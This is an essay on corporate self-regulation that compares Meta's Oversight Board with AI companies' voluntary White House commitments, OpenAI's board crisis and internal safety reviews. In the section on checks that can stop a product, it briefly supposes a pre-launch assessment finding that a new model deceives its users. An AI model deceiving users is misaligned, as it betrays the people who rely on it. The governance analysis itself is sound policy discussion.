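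In May 2026 the Board announced new money to keep it running through 2028. Carozza, the Board's co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had also renewed its promise to refer difficult cases. The sum was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024. The Board's survival after 2028 therefore depends on Meta, which could end the funding just to save money.

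Platformer reported that one option is for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms. The Board has hoped from the start to serve other platforms. In its five-year account, it concedes that no other company has joined it or built an equivalent. This fits Vaidhyanathan's argument that firms rarely accept limits their rivals can avoid.

### Which predictions held

The Board says its work has made Meta "more accountable, more transparent." Douek agrees that the Board is an improvement but calls that a low bar, since the alternative was Zuckerberg deciding everything in private. They differ mainly over what to measure. The Board points to procedures Meta has adopted, while Douek wants to know what those procedures achieve and worries that public respect for the Board discourages people from asking.

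Vaidhyanathan was right about the algorithms and the advertising, which remain outside the Board's authority. He was wrong that the Board would influence nothing that matters, since it has influenced how Facebook handles bias against Arabic speakers and secret government requests. The prediction that it would become Facebook's puppet was also wrong.

The evidence doesn't show whether the Board has delayed regulation, but some governments have regulated platforms anyway. In 2022 the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give reasons for removing a post, involve a human in appeals, and allow a further appeal to an outside arbitrator. Texas, Florida and India have also passed rules on appeals or complaints. Douek notes that much of this legislation relies on procedure, as the Board does. The Board may therefore have helped shape regulation instead of preventing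 it, though lawmakers could have taken the same ideas from ordinary courts. Meta's representatives have cited the Board in congressional hearings, but nobody can know what Congress would have done without it.

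## AI companies' voluntary commitments and internal safety bodies

Vaidhyanathan has written about AI mainly as a teacher and as a critic of systems already in use. In a May 2023 Guardian column, *My students are using AI to cheat*, he wrote that chatbots only faked knowledge and got things right by coincidence, which is no longer a fair description of them. His political criticism holds up better. He pointed to predictive software that had led American police and courts to punish Black people disproportionately, and to machine learning in insurance and health care that ran "mostly without transparency, accountability, oversight or regulation". He thought people were instead worrying about futures out of *The Matrix*, encouraged by developers who had grown rich building the technology, and argued that this distraction helped irresponsible companies exploit the public.

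Vaidhyanathan does not appear to have commented publicly on AI companies' voluntary commitments (public promises that no law compels them to keep) or their internal safety bodies (the boards, committees and teams that check the risks of their models). Many of these commitments concern the future dangers that he considered a distraction in 2023. But his argument from incentives does not depend on the kind of harm, and his point about unilateral disarmament should be strongest in AI because the companies are close rivals. His argument suggests asking who can overrule any such check, what it covers and what a company loses by breaking it.

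### The promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The first two commitments were to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to share information about risks with governments and other companies. The next two, on security, were to protect model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model) and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The last four, on public trust, were to label AI-made sound and images, report what models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

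The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so it excluded everything the companies were already selling. This had a practical reason, since companies cannot do pre-release testing on models they have already released. But Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, described a similar pattern in the institute's *What Normal Americans, Not AI Companies, Want for AI*, saying that OpenAI's calls for regulation always came with a qualifier that exempted its existing products.

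In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, they split the promise to research risks to society into four indicators, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

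OpenAI came top with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. The average was 53 percent. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the companies' individual scores work out at 17.)

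These figures measure published evidence rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the others without saying so. Some secrecy about security is also justified, because a detailed description of the defences might help a thief. This does not justify secrecy about rewards for reporting flaws, which outsiders must know about to claim, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment too.

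Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Companies that did not make images or audio got full marks on the commitment to label such content. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores fit Vaidhyanathan's argument fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams; OpenAI did not. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, those companies scored well partly because they had promised things they were already doing.

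The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them, so each company could decide what a promise required. In 2024 MLex, a regulatory news service, collected progress reports from the original signatories and found Biden administration officials happy with them. Critics were less satisfied, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, complained about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so breaking a public promise carries some legal risk. But the companies committed only "generally" to empowering their safety teams, and it would be hard to prove that any of them had broken such a vague promise.

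### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more formal power over the company than any promise to the White House did. The company began as a nonprofit meant to benefit all of humanity. When it added a profit-making arm in 2019 to attract investment, it capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid" (Caputo, 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*).

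Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, many of whom had a financial stake in the company, had threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board. Fan and Nguyen note in a law review article on how AI start-ups are governed that Altman later rejoined the board.

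Nobody had the legal authority to overrule the board's decision, but the staff and Microsoft could make it too damaging to uphold, because without its researchers OpenAI would have been worth little to anyone, including the nonprofit. Vaidhyanathan had expected little help from employees in restraining a company, and at OpenAI they helped defeat the board that was supposed to restrain it.

Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) concluded in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that slowing AI down will require "top-down government regulation". Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, came to a similar view. They held that the profit motive had inevitably compromised OpenAI's unusual structure, according to *The Illusion of Self-Governance*, a blog post by The Digital Speaker about their argument.

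Toner and McCauley were parties to the dispute, however, and it is unclear whether the board acted over safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and, according to the company's March 2024 summary, found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. The case therefore offers little evidence that profit defeated a decision about safety, but much better evidence that the board could not enforce a major decision. A decision to halt a profitable product for safety reasons would have had to get past the same staff and investor.

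### Checks that can stop a product

Digital Citizens Alliance's *When 'Move Fast and Break Things' Breaks People* treats the AI industry's voluntary commitments and internal review boards as a repeat of what social media companies did. But the comparison with Facebook fails in one important way, because an AI company's internal checks can stop a product.

Wang and colleagues found that Google and Inflection, for example, had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process. If an assessment showed that a new model deceived its users, the company could cancel the release.

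Facebook's Oversight Board has never had that kind of power, and withholding a flagship model would be more than the cosmetic change Vaidhyanathan's argument predicts. The difference is partly due to timing. An AI company can test a model before anyone uses it and keep it off the market with a single decision, whereas Facebook's ranking software was already running and earning money when people began to object to it.

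Cancelling such a release might also make commercial sense, since businesses do not want a model that deceives them. A model that pleased customers but endangered other people would be a harder test. A company that writes the standard, runs the tests and decides whether to release the model could lower the standard when a rival was about to release something better.

Outside testers make that harder to do unnoticed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, examine their models directly and assess the risks. Of the 16 companies, Wang and colleagues credited only these two with sharing non-public information with the government. But permission to assess a model does not include the power to block its release.

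Internal checks also depend on staff who can report bad news. Caputo argued that safety teams inside AI companies would be largely ineffective unless they were independent, and pointed to government agencies designed to be insulated from presidential control as a model. The Oversight Board's members have some of that protection, because the company cannot remove them for their rulings. Safety researchers inside an AI company work much closer to the product, but their employer can usually fire them.

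AI companies have some secrets that all staff must keep, including those who work on safety. But if a company makes the rules on sensitive information, investigates alleged breaches and imposes the punishment, even a justified dismissal could make other researchers more careful about what they tell outside testers.

### Restraint by a single company

A company could also hold back earlier, by postponing the training of a model. If a developer delayed its next training run by some weeks to improve its security, its model weights might become much harder to steal. But the delay would not bind other companies, and the developer could continue its own smaller experiments in the meantime, so dangerous capabilities might arrive almost as soon. In a close race, a longer delay would set the developer back further without stopping its rivals.

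Anthropic has more legal room for such restraint because it is a public-benefit corporation, whose directors can weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. That answers Vaidhyanathan's claim that a duty to shareholders prevents restraint, but members of the public cannot sue to enforce the purpose. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* argues that such structures work in practice as "accountability shields", and notes that private companies can raise vast sums without public filings.

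If Anthropic broke a safety promise, the main damage would be to its reputation with customers, officials and its own staff. That could matter to a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals. A promise to wait a fixed number of weeks would be more precise than most of the promises companies made to the White House. But outsiders cannot easily see when a training run begins, so they would probably depend on the company, or on a leak from its staff, to learn that it had started early.

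### Preparing the ground for law

The best defence of voluntary commitments is that they are a step towards law. The companies that signed the White House commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Meanwhile, companies can try different methods and use the same ones in several countries, an advantage Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In 2023 there was no settled way to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a detailed law passed that summer might have made a poor method compulsory.

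There is some evidence that voluntary commitments can work. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to write safety frameworks, documents explaining how they will identify and manage severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, then published technical reports on implementing them. In September 2025 California made the practice a legal duty for the largest developers by passing SB 53, which requires them to publish a framework and follow it.

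Voluntary commitments can also outlast government rules. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and his successor rescinded it in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the commitments. They survived partly because they required so little, with no monitoring or penalties for the new administration to dismantle.

More than three years after the first companies signed, Congress has not passed a law to replace the commitments. West suspects that AI companies support some rules to prevent bolder ones, much as Douek thought Facebook might use its Board to avoid regulation. Even if legislators pass a law, it may require little more than what the industry already does if they use that as their starting point. California's law requires companies to follow frameworks that they still write themselves.

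Vaidhyanathan's argument is compatible with voluntary safety work that leads to binding rules. Wang and colleagues propose changes that would make voluntary commitments more useful to lawmakers. Each commitment would state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Companies would also publicly report what they had done, perhaps six months after signing. The commitments on image-based sexual abuse that the White House obtained in 2024 already follow some of this advice.
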